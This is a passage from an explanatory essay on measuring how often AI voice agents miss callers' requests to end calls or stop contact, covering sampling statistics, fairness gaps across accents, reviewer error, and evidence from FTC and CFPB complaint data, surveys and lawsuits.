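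The 85% recall estimate depends on five misses in a sample of 1,000 unflagged calls. The exact 95% confidence interval for that miss rate is about 0.16% to 1.16%, or 158 to 1,128 misses among all unflagged calls, so recall could be anywhere from 70.5% to 94.5%. This range covers only the uncertainty from the unflagged sample, and would be wider if reviewers had also checked just some of the 3,000 flagged calls.

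A sample that seems large can be far too small to measure recall. Vendors of legal search software often say a random sample of 385 documents has a margin of error of 5 points, and one of 2,400 has a margin of 2 points. Grossman and Cormack point out that the margin for recall is several times larger. Recall depends only on the relevant items, which here are the withdrawals. A random 385 of the company's 100,000 calls would contain about 12 withdrawals, so if recall were 85%, its margin of error would be about 20 points. A sample of 2,400 calls would contain about 76, for a margin of about 8 points.

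A small sample can also overstate the agent's recall. If reviewers listened to only 100 unflagged calls, they would have a 61% chance of finding no misses, in which case the estimated recall would be 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, notes that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a perverse incentive to take smaller samples. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%.

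Reporting a range removes much of this incentive if the range is sound. Webber compared nine ways of calculating one. In simulated legal searches, a common method based on the bell curve produced "95%" ranges that contained the true recall only 86% of the time. In a real evaluation, it gave one team's recall an upper limit of 107%. Webber recommends a method that starts from a weak assumption about how many relevant items each part of the collection holds, updates it with the sample, and then draws many plausible values of recall. In the simulated searches, its ranges contained the true recall 95% of the time. For the company's calls, a similar calculation gives about 72% to 94%, so the choice of method matters little here, though it matters much more when reviewers find at most one miss.

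Webber also tested how to divide a fixed number of reviews between flagged and unflagged items. Assigning about 20% to flagged items and 80% to unflagged ones gave nearly the narrowest possible range for recall in most situations, but a rougher estimate of precision.

### Listening where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more missed withdrawals in the same time if a second detector picks out suspicious calls for them. This detector should be over-sensitive, selecting any call with a "well", a mention of being busy, a long silence or a sudden hang-up, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

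Suppose the screen selects 7,000 of the 97,000 unflagged calls, and reviewers have time for 4,000 in total.

| Unflagged calls | Number | Reviewed | Misses found | Calls each miss represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the screen | 7,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 7 | 420 |
| Not selected | 90,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 30 | 60 |

Each weight in the fifth column is the number of calls in that group divided by the number reviewed. The total is 480 misses, so recall is again about 85%, but the 95% range is now roughly 80% to 88%. A random sample of 4,000 unflagged calls would contain about 20 misses and give a range of about 78% to 90%. So most of the improvement over the original range comes from reviewing four times as many calls, and the screen then narrows the range by about a third.

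An evaluator who forgot the weights would apply the rate of 62 misses in 4,000 calls to all 97,000 and estimate recall at only 64%. An evaluator who ignored the 90,000 calls that the screen did not select would get 87%, which is slightly too high. The overestimate could be much larger if the screen shared the agent's weaknesses. For example, a screen that uses the agent's speech recognition will not flag "actually about eight".

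The 90,000 calls therefore need a substantial share of the reviews. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, faced a similar choice when they paid people to find duplicate records in databases. They recommend drawing about 10% of the reviewed items from outside the suspicious set, which worked well on their data. Here, 10% of the reviews would cover only 400 of the 90,000 calls. Each miss found would represent 225 calls, so one miss more or fewer would shift the estimated recall by about five points.

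Evaluators can refine the method by giving more suspicious-looking calls within each group a higher chance of being chosen. A call that was five times as likely to be chosen then counts one-fifth as much. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this combination of grouping and weighting on six datasets. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about one-ninth the average squared error of 100 random labels.

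The gains were usually much smaller than that. On a breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by suspicion alone did slightly worse than choosing at random, because the suspicion scores were poor. Adding groups made the method 1.65 times as efficient as random choice. On another dataset, adding groups made the results worse. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro estimated error rates, not recall, but the same reasoning applies to counting misses among unflagged calls.

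### When reviewers find no misses

Suppose testers record 50 people with the same accent refusing a call, and the agent catches all 50 refusals. The agent could still miss other refusals in that accent. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would catch all 50 about 8% of the time.

A miss rate m is ruled out with 95% confidence if it would produce a perfect score no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05

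A company needs at least 299 refusals from one accent group, all caught, before it can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate for that group is below 1%. If the agent misses one, the company needs about 475. When there are no misses, the rule of three gives a quick approximation of the upper limit. After n refusals, the miss rate could be as high as 3/n.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as an age group. Each subgroup needs its own sample of 300, because a system that catches every withdrawal by Australian speakers may still miss withdrawals by Scottish speakers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for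 them.

Small tests support only weak claims. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) audited 25 apparent false alarms from AI systems that check other systems' answers for errors. None was clearly a false alarm, but by the rule of three, the true share of clear false alarms among such flags could still be as high as 12%. Of the 25 flags, 22 correctly detected a different error from the one being tested. A voice agent's correct flag could likewise be counted as a false alarm if the agent flags an objection to recording but the test covers only requests to end the call.

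The rule assumes independent refusals, and ten recordings of one person are not independent. Suppose 30 people each record ten refusals, and the correlation between results for the same person is 0.3. The 300 recordings then carry about as much information as 81 separate people would:

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 81

With no misses, the company could claim a miss rate below about 4%, not 1%.

### Comparing groups of speakers

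The recall gap is the difference between two groups' recall. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning call a gap of zero "equal opportunity", meaning that people who withdraw consent are equally likely to be understood in either group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) also describes a stricter standard, "equalized odds", which requires equal false alarm rates as well. The stricter standard also matters here, because an agent could close its recall gap by hanging up on everyone in one group.

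Precision and F-scores are poor measures for comparing missed withdrawals between groups because they depend on how often each group withdraws. Suppose an agent catches 80% of withdrawals and wrongly flags 1% of other calls in both groups. Its precision is about 90% in a group where 10% of calls contain a withdrawal, but about 62% in a group where 2% do.

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) gives an extreme example from software that decides whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. A program that always answered "yes" would have an F-score of 98.6 on one set of names and 18.5 on another, because 97.3% of the pairs in the first set matched and only 10.2% in the second did. The researchers mistakenly relied on F-scores before switching to recall.

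The number of speakers matters more than the number of recordings. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend averaging each person's results first and then averaging over people, so that one talkative speaker can't dominate. They also work out how many speakers a comparison needs. To detect a 10-point gap in word error rate when individuals typically differ by 15 points, the number in each group is:

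2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a 5-point gap, each group needs four times as many speakers, or about 141. Comparing recall requires more people if each contributes only one refusal, because a single success or failure provides much less information than an average over many words. Distinguishing 90% recall from 80% takes about 200 people per group.

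Existing speech collections vary a lot in how many people they include and how many recordings each person makes. *VIBE* (2026), a test of bias in audio models, uses recordings of 406 people with six different first languages, each reading the same paragraph once. It also uses 24 people, four for each accent, reading the same 400 sentences. The smaller group produces far more recordings but provides much less evidence about an accent, because one unusual speaker supplies a quarter of the recordings for that accent. The Sonos collection of voice commands has about 170,000 recordings from 1,038 people, according to *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026), or about 164 each.

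Real calls may never include enough withdrawals from a small group. If 2% of the company's callers have a particular accent and withdraw as often as everyone else, the 100,000 calls contain only about 64 withdrawals in that accent. Even if the company reviewed every call, it couldn't establish that the miss rate for this group is below 1%, so it would have to recruit volunteers.

A gap in error rates between groups may also have a cause other than group membership. Herron and colleagues ran three speech recognition models on Fair-Speech, a collection of commands from 593 people. Men seemed to have about twice the error rate of women, and people aged 31 to 45 did worse than everyone else. Both differences disappeared when the researchers compared people who were alike in every other recorded respect, but Black speakers still had higher error rates than others.

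The result for people aged 31 to 45 was a warning that something other than age may have affected recall, because voices change little in middle age. An evaluator can run the same check by comparing two groups that should have equal recall. If their recall differs, their recordings probably differ in some other way, such as background noise.

Herron and colleagues also suggest leaving out speakers with extreme error rates, since their difficulties may have nothing to do with their group. This makes sense for studying an accent, but a test of withdrawals should keep these speakers, because someone whose speech the software almost never recognizes correctly is most likely to be stuck on the call.

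### Same words, or each group's own words?

Testers can have both groups say the same phrases or let each group use its own. Herron and colleagues accept either design, as long as testers choose it deliberately.

The two kinds of gap can differ greatly. In the earlier example of two groups that hedge at different rates, recall was 82% for one and 56% for the other. If both groups used the average mix of direct and hedged requests, recall would be 69% for each.

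The whole 26-point gap therefore comes from wording, so better speech recognition would not narrow it. A matched test would show no gap. An evaluator should report both the matched and unmatched gaps, because the first indicates what needs fixing and the second shows how much worse off one group is in practice.

### Estimating what every reviewer missed

Reviewers overlook things too. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites a review which found that people working alone missed a median of 5% of relevant medical studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. A reviewer who has listened to ordinary survey answers all morning may easily overlook a withdrawal such as "I'm actually about to eat".

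Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate what both of them missed. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals, and software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects their inspectors overlooked.

Suppose two reviewers separately listen to the same batch of calls. One finds 80 withdrawals, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 48 of the first reviewer's 80, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the withdrawals, the 60 on the second list imply a total of 100:

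80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the reviewers found 92 different withdrawals, so about 8 remain unfound. Statisticians often use a version of this estimate that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It works better for small numbers and gives a total of 99.8 here.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* (Boender, Op de Coul and colleagues, 2020) used this version to check two national registries. One had 213 cases, the other had 142, and 107 appeared in both, which implies about 282 cases in total. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a case. Including people whose HIV status was unknown raised the number of matches to 129 and the estimate to 330.

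The researchers list four conditions for the method. The set of cases must be clearly defined, the matching must be reliable, the two sources must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source. Withdrawals violate the last condition, because "Stop calling me" is much easier to notice than "I have a small matter today".

The estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same kind of refusal. Suppose the batch also contains 40 indirect refusals that neither reviewer recognises. The true total is then 140, but the two lists and their overlap are unchanged, so the estimate is still 100. Two reviewers from the same background could therefore agree closely and both miss refusals that people from another group would express differently.

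*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because with only two you can't tell whether they depend on each other. A useful third source would be a person who grew up hearing that style of refusal. In a test with volunteers, the third source could be the volunteers themselves, who can say afterwards when they first tried to leave.

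Reviewers' false alarms raise the estimate instead. If the second reviewer also marked ten ordinary calls as withdrawals, their list would have 70 entries, the overlap would stay at 48, and the estimate would rise to 117. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, show that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the other list's precision, the share of its entries that are correct. They compared a simple text search of computer code with a complete record. Of the search's results, 81.8% were correct, so the estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

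The two errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible total is poor evidence that either is small. Capture-recapture is most useful as a warning that reviewers have missed withdrawals. If two careful reviewers find few of the same withdrawals, neither list is close to complete.

### Hang-ups, transcripts and reviewers' mistakes

A hang-up is often a refusal, but with no words for an evaluator to label. The person may have given up after the agent ignored them, preferred to leave without speaking, or lost their connection. Evaluators who exclude hang-ups will miss many of the people the agent treated worst, but counting every hang-up as a withdrawal would blame the agent for dropped lines.

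A call contains a miss if the person said "I've got to go", the agent carried on and the person then hung up, even though the call ended as the person wanted. If the person hung up without speaking, the agent had nothing to transcribe, so the call belongs in a separate count. Calls are harder to classify when the person said something over the agent's speech that reviewers can't make out. Suppose the company has 400 of these calls, none of them included in its estimate of 485 misses. Recall stays at 85% if none was a withdrawal and falls to 75% if all were. The company should publish both figures unless it has evidence about which is closer.

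A lack of reported problems is weak evidence when many people had no chance to report one. *Missing data as data* gives the example of crime reports. If 99% of a city's residents say they have not been burgled, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% of residents leaves much more doubt. An agent that annoys people into hanging up within ten seconds may likewise have few missed withdrawals on record because few people stayed long enough for it to miss one.

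Reviewing transcripts instead of audio can completely hide a difference in recall between groups. Suppose two groups each make 100 withdrawals. Speech recognition garbles 10 of the first group's withdrawals and 30 of the second's beyond recognition, and the agent acts on 80% of the rest. A reviewer with only the transcripts sees 72 successes out of 90 for the first group and 56 out of 70 for the second, so recall appears to be 80% for both. Recall measured from the audio is 72% for the first group and 56% for the second.

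Because real misses are so rare, even a few false alarms by reviewers can also distort the recall estimate. If a reviewer wrongly marks one ordinary call in 200 as a withdrawal, the sample of 1,000 unflagged calls will contain about five false misses along with the five real ones, and estimated recall will fall from 85% to 74%. If reviewers instead notice only 80% of the real misses, an estimate of 85% means true recall is about 82%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss and a random selection of the other calls.

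Even experts who follow the same instructions disagree. Grossman and Cormack say that one expert's choice of relevant documents would typically score about 65% recall and 65% precision when measured against another's. Those figures come from legal documents and may not hold for phone calls. Still, an evaluator should calculate how well one reviewer scores against another before concluding that an agent with 75% recall has failed.

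Reviewers should not know which calls the agent flagged. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answers. Hiding the flag is harder with recorded calls than with documents, because anyone who hears the agent say "Of course, goodbye" knows it flagged the call. Having reviewers label each remark before they hear the rest of the call, as suggested earlier, solves this problem too.

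### Scripted, acted and real calls

No single kind of test call measures everything.

| Kind of call | What the evaluator knows | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted: volunteers say fixed phrases | The exact words and their meaning | Nobody chooses how to refuse | Comparing accents on the same words |
| Acted: volunteers get a situation and use their own words | What the volunteer was told to want | Nobody is really annoyed or late for dinner | Comparing how groups phrase refusals |
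| Real: people who didn't know they would want to leave | Only what the recording reveals | Few refusals, and few people from small groups | Estimating overall recall |

Acted calls have one advantage over real ones because the evaluator can set the scope of the withdrawal in advance, so reviewers don't have to guess what the person wanted. A volunteer's card might read, "You are happy to finish this call, but you don't want another." The agent then makes one mistake if it hangs up at once and another if it phones again the next week.

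Fair-Speech used a similar approach for commands to voice assistants. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) explains that participants gave their own commands in response to prompts about tasks such as playing music or making a call. The prompts kept the topics comparable without specifying every word.

Scripted refusals are most realistic when they interrupt a live agent. Dong and colleagues played a recorded interruption at a moment chosen during the conversation. This method would work well here because every agent would hear the same recording while it was talking. Dong and colleagues also had 20 people check a tenth of their material, and the majority agreed with the intended action 97.9% of the time.

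AI callers are cheaper than volunteers and can place thousands of calls overnight. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), they may behave differently from people, and automatic scoring may disagree with a person's judgment of the same conversation. If an AI caller always said "I would like to end this call," almost any agent would score well. These callers are useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but they can't establish how many real withdrawals an agent misses.

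A test also has to cover enough kinds of refusal. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) found that standard tests of document search left 40% to 50% of the subject areas in their collections untested, and that performance varied up to threefold between areas. For voice agents, refusals can differ in scope (five types), directness (three levels) and timing (over the agent's speech or after it), which makes 30 combinations. Testing each combination with 300 refusals would take 9,000 recordings per accent.

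Few companies will pay for that many. With 30 refusals per combination, the total is 900, and catching all 30 in one combination shows only that the agent's miss rate there is probably below 10%. Thirty is still enough to reveal a serious weakness, such as missing half of all hedged requests to stop recording. The company can then collect more recordings for the combinations where the agent did worst, and use new speakers to check whether a fix worked.

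### A reporting template

The entries below continue the example of the company with 100,000 calls. The figures that have not appeared before are also invented.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and calls | Version 4.1 of the agent; 100,000 survey calls in March |
| What counts as a withdrawal | Ordinary-listener standard; each call counted once |
| Flagged calls | 3,000, all reviewed; precision 90% |
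| Unflagged calls | 60 misses in 1,000 of the 7,000 suspicious calls; 2 misses in 3,000 of the other 90,000 |
| Recall by the end of the call | 85% (95% range 80% to 88%) |
| First-attempt recall | 66% |
| Repeats | 22% of people asked at least twice; 9% asked three times or more |
| Time to compliance | 71% of requests to end the call took effect within 10 seconds |
| Recall by scope | Stop speaking 93%; end the call 86%; stop recording 58%; never call again 79% |
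| Recall gap, same words | 91% for 200 general American speakers; 82% for 200 Scottish speakers |
| Recall gap, own words | 88% and 74% for the same speakers in acted calls |
| Hang-ups | 6,200 without a word; 400 after speech that nobody could make out, which would lower recall to 75% if all were withdrawals |
| Reviewers | Two per apparent miss, working from audio that stopped before the agent's reply; kappa 0.71 |
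| Not tested | Callers under 18; languages other than English; people with severe speech impairments |

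## What complaints, surveys and lawsuits show

A company can sample its own recordings to estimate how many withdrawals its voice agent misses. Outsiders can't hear those recordings, so they mostly rely on complaints, surveys and lawsuits. All three include many people who say they asked a caller to stop and kept getting calls. But these sources rarely include the words the person used, and the official complaint counts don't separate AI callers from human ones.

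### What the FTC counts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of telephone numbers whose owners don't want sales calls. People submitted 2,618,077 complaints in the year to September 30, 2025, according to the FTC's *Do Not Call Data Book 2025* (2025). Of these, 1,601,611 were about robocalls and 802,144 were about live callers. In the remaining 214,322, people didn't give the type of call.

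Robocall complaints averaged about 133,000 a month that year, up from about 92,000 the year before. The FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025) puts the peak at more than 375,000 a month in fiscal 2017 and credits the agency's enforcement with part of the fall since then. These numbers count complaints about unwanted calls, so they can change even if callers honour requests to stop as often as before.

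The FTC accepts complaints about any robocall, but it accepts complaints about live callers only after checking that the person's number is on the Do Not Call Registry. If a woman with an unregistered number tells a human salesman to stop calling and he calls again the next day, the FTC won't count her complaint.

Voice agents don't fit clearly into either complaint category, live caller or robocall. Someone who gets a call from an agent with a natural voice may report a live caller, and the FTC will reject that complaint if the number isn't registered. Someone else may report the same agent as a robocall. We can't tell from the totals how many complaints involve conversational AI.

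Many of the callers are criminals. Imposter calls were among the five most common complaint topics in 2025, and the FTC says that callers who refuse to follow the rules can easily fake their caller ID. A fraudster who hears "stop calling me" and calls again has ignored the withdrawal of consent rather than failed to detect it.

### "Have you asked this company to stop calling you?"

The FTC has asked people who file Do Not Call complaints whether they had asked the company to stop calling, and some of its older reports give the number who said yes. In the *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book FY 2011* (2011), the monthly figures add up to 1,104,184 out of 2,272,662 complaints, or 48.6%. In the *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book FY 2016* (2016), they add up to 2,389,035 out of 5,340,234, or 44.7%. The number of complaints more than doubled between those years, but the share of people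 who said yes changed little.

The 2025 edition doesn't print this count and refers readers to the FTC's website for it. The site offers daily complaint files, but their listed fields don't include the answer to this question. As of late November 2026, the fiscal 2025 edition was still the newest annual edition on the FTC's list.

The 44.7% figure counts people who said they had told the company to stop, whether or not it called again afterwards, so it shouldn't be read as a miss rate. A man who says "take me off your list" for the first time and complains ten minutes later can truthfully answer yes, even if the company removes his number that evening. People could also complain without answering the question, so the count may leave out some who had told the company to stop.

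The count also doesn't distinguish a spoken request from a letter or a pressed key. The 2016 figures give some idea of how much this matters, because the form also asked whether the call was a recorded message. People answered yes to that question in 3,401,614 complaints. The "yes" answers to the two questions add up to 5,790,649, which is 450,415 more than the total number of complaints, so people answered yes to both in at least that many complaints.

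An ordinary recorded message can't understand speech, so these people may have pressed a key, asked on an earlier call or spoken to a person who came on the line later. They account for at least 19% of the complaints in which someone had asked the company to stop, and better speech recognition might not have helped many of them.

### Contact after a request to stop

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles complaints about financial companies, has a category for contact that continues after a person has asked for it to stop. In its annual report on debt collection, the CFPB (2025) counted about 207,800 debt-collection complaints for 2024. Of those about communication tactics, 34% were in this category, 51% were about frequent or repeated calls, 10% about abusive language and 5% about calls outside the permitted hours. Among complaints about electronic messages, 32% were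 about contact after a request to stop.

The 34% is a share of a fairly small group. The fourth most common issue in debt-collection complaints made up 7% of them, and communication tactics appear to rank below it. If so, contact by these tactics after a request to stop was the main issue in at most about 2.4% of the complaints that the Bureau analysed:

0.34 × 0.07 ≈ 0.024

This may understate the problem, because people choose the issue that best describes what happened. Someone who gets 40 more calls after asking a collector to stop could reasonably choose "frequent or repeated calls". Ignored requests also appear among complaints about collectors who threatened to contact other people or shared information improperly. In 27% of these, the person complaining said the collector had contacted them after being told not to.

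The Bureau's analysis also leaves out complaints in which the company didn't confirm that it had a commercial relationship with the person. So it may exclude complaints from people who keep getting calls about a stranger's debt, even though they have a particularly good reason to say "stop calling me".

Of the complaints sent to them, companies closed 27% with "non-monetary relief", a category that includes stopping unwanted calls and correcting credit records. Some people may therefore have gotten a company to act by complaining to a federal agency after asking the company directly had failed.

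### What a survey adds

Complaints can't show how often requests to stop calls fail, because people whose calls stop have no reason to complain. A survey also includes those people, so it can count both successful and failed requests, which are needed to calculate a failure rate.

The Bureau published such a survey in January 2017. About 40% of people who had been contacted about a debt said they had asked a creditor or collector to stop contacting them. Three in four of those who asked said the contact continued.

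A success rate of 25% is very low, but it covers everything from hearing a request to acting on it. It also depends on people's memories, and they may remember an ignored request better than one that worked. Some requests may have had no legal force, since federal law requires debt collectors to stop all contact only when a person asks in writing.

The survey is also too old to be of much use in judging today's voice agents, because most respondents were probably dealing with human callers, letters and simple recordings. A human collector who hears "please stop calling" and calls again the next week has usually understood the request. So I think the survey is better evidence that companies often failed to comply with requests than that callers failed to understand them.

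In the survey, requests failed for 75% of the people who asked for contact to stop. In 2024, 34% of complaints about communication tactics involved an ignored request, but many of the people who complained may never have asked for contact to stop. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that things improved.

### "A tiny share of contacts"

The debt-collection industry replies that complaints are a tiny share of its contacts with consumers. This is a fair objection to using raw totals, because a company that doubles its calls should expect about twice as many complaints if nothing else changes. The increase wouldn't mean that its agents had become worse at listening.

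A company can get very few complaints per call and ignore a large share of requests to stop. Suppose an agent makes 10 million calls, people ask it to stop in 1% of them, and it misses 30% of those requests. That is 30,000 missed requests. If one in a hundred of those people complains, the company gets 300 complaints, or about one for every 33,000 calls. An agent that missed only 3% of requests would get about one for every 333,000 calls. Both complaint rates look tiny, although the first agent misses ten times as many requests.

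Robocalls as a whole have a similar ratio of complaints to calls. *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a national estimate by YouMail, a company that sells protection from robocalls. The FTC received an average of 133,000 robocall complaints a month in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 32,000 calls in YouMail's estimate. The two figures cover different periods, and some robocalls are welcome, such as a reminder from a dentist. But the total includes a great many illegal calls, so a low complaint rate is poor evidence that a caller behaves well.

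The industry's reply would be much stronger if it published the share of requests to stop that its members honour. Collectors can measure this better than any government agency because they record many of their calls.

### How many people leave an AI interview?

An experiment can also show what share of people end a conversation with an AI. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. About 5% of the applicants interviewed by the AI ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to an AI. When applicants could choose, most picked the AI.

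The 5% is rare direct evidence about people leaving a live conversation with a voice agent. But these people wanted a job, so they had a strong reason to stay. In Leybzon and colleagues' survey calls, where the person had nothing to gain, 41% of those who answered hung up during the introduction. Those people may have objected to surveys more than to AI, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of AI. They do suggest that a company can't assume a withdrawal rate from one kind of call applies to another.

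The experiment also doesn't show how often the AI missed a withdrawal of consent. An applicant who said "I'd rather speak to a person" and got another interview question might have given up asking and finished the interview. That applicant would not be among the 5%, and someone would have to listen to the completed interviews to find such cases.

### Who doesn't complain

People complain about a missed withdrawal only if they notice that the agent ignored it, know where to report it and think the effort worthwhile. Someone who hangs up after two failed attempts to withdraw may consider the matter closed. Someone who refused indirectly may blame themselves for not being clearer. People who speak little English or have difficulty speaking may be the most likely to have their withdrawals missed and find it hardest to complain.

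Complaint counts can rank groups in the wrong order when some groups complain less often than others. Suppose an agent misses 1,000 withdrawals from one group of speakers, and 5% of those misses lead to complaints. It misses 3,000 from another group of the same size, but only 1% lead to complaints. The company receives 50 complaints from the first group and 30 from the second, although the agent missed three times as many withdrawals from the second.

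The FTC's figures by state have the same problem. In fiscal 2025, Arizona had 1,028 complaints per 100,000 people and Hawaii had 393. People in Arizona may get more unwanted calls, or they may be more likely to report them, and the complaint counts alone don't show which.

Researchers can't use the FTC's daily complaint files to compare people with different accents, because the files list each person's reported city and state and details of the call, but not their language, accent or disabilities. A company could invite people to give this information when they complain. To learn about those who don't complain, it would have to contact a random sample of the people it had called, preferably without using the same voice agent.

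Some complaints also come from people who misunderstand the rules. Companies may call recent customers whose numbers are on the Do Not Call Registry, and the FTC says many people don't know about this exception. But the exception ends once the customer asks the company to stop its sales calls, so an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a complaint just because the first call was lawful.

### Was the request unheard, misunderstood or disregarded?

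Lawsuits can give more detail about individual calls than complaint statistics, but a lawsuit over AI-voice calls, such as *Scolaro v. Insurance Supermarket* (2026), begins with one side's allegations. The person suing can describe what they said and what the caller did next, but usually can't tell whether the software missed the words, misinterpreted them, or correctly recorded a request that the company then ignored.

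The TCPA allows a person to recover $500 for each unlawful call, and a court can award up to three times as much if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. The person suing therefore has a reason to say that the company ignored the request, while the company has a reason to blame its speech recognition.

Two cases discussed earlier show how records can help explain why a request wasn't followed, although neither request was made to an AI voice. Natalie Zagury says the water-treatment company confirmed her opt-out by text before it phoned her. If so, the company had received her message, and the calls must have another explanation. In Emily Schweitzer's case, the dispute was about what her words meant, not whether the bank's employee had heard them.

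The recording and system logs of an AI call could often show whether the software misheard a request to stop or someone chose to ignore it. The person suing would have to obtain them before the company deleted them, and many lawsuits settle before such evidence becomes public. A court could also rule against the company without determining which happened, because the call can be unlawful either way.

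### Matching complaints to recordings

Before any lawsuit, the company that made the call can use complaints to find recordings in which its agent missed a withdrawal of consent.

Complaints to the CFPB should be the easiest to match to calls. The agency sent about 159,700 of the 2024 debt-collection complaints to companies for a response. A company that can confirm it has dealings with the person can usually look up their number and find the calls.

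Matching a complaint to a call takes more work with the FTC's daily files because the listed fields don't include the person's own number. They do include the number that appeared on the person's phone, the time of the call, and the person's city and state. For example, a complaint might report a call at 2:10 p.m. to someone in Tucson. If the company made 300 calls from the reported number between 2:00 and 2:20, but only two were to customers in Tucson, a reviewer can listen to both in a few minutes.

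If neither recording fits, the reviewer should try a wider range of times, because people misremember when a call came. If no call fits, someone else may have faked the company's number. The FTC doesn't verify the details in complaints, so a match between a complaint and a call is only a lead until someone listens to the recording.

The call that prompted the complaint may not contain the withdrawal. A woman who asked the agent to stop in March might complain only after a third call in May. The reviewer should search all the earlier calls to her number for her first request to stop. The company has to keep recordings long enough for this search, although deleting them quickly would better protect privacy.

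The reviewer can then compare each recording with the system's logs.

| What the reviewer finds | Likely failure | Where to look for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| The request is in the recording but missing or garbled in the transcript | Unheard | Interruption handling or speech recognition |
| The transcript is right, but the system labelled the request as something else | Misunderstood | The classifier or language model |
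| The label is right, but the agent kept talking or the company called again | Disregarded | The agent's instructions or the calling list |
| No recording contains a request | Unknown | Texts, emails and calls made by contractors |

The third row includes both companies that deliberately persisted and software that failed. A company that instructed its agent to make one more offer chose to disregard the request. But if the agent sent an opt-out to a database that rejected it, nobody may have known about the failure.

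Suppose a company finds 120 recordings in which people who later complained had asked its AI agent to stop. The agent did not detect 20 of the requests, misinterpreted 30, and recognized the other 70 but did not act on them. Perfect speech recognition would have helped at most 20 of these people, so the company should probably start with the agent's instructions and the calling lists.

These proportions may not hold for all missed withdrawals, because complaints will tend to overrepresent disregarded requests relative to misunderstood hints. A person who says "stop calling me", hears "of course" and gets another call the next day has an obvious grievance, but someone whose "now's not great" went unnoticed may not think of it as a request.

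So a company still needs a random sample of its other calls to estimate recall, and should count the calls linked to complaints separately.

The matched recordings are also useful test material because they contain the words of people who really wanted the calls to stop. A company could ask those people for permission to use their recordings, although some will reasonably object to hearing from it again. It could instead write new test phrases based on the kinds of request that failed and have volunteers record them in several accents.
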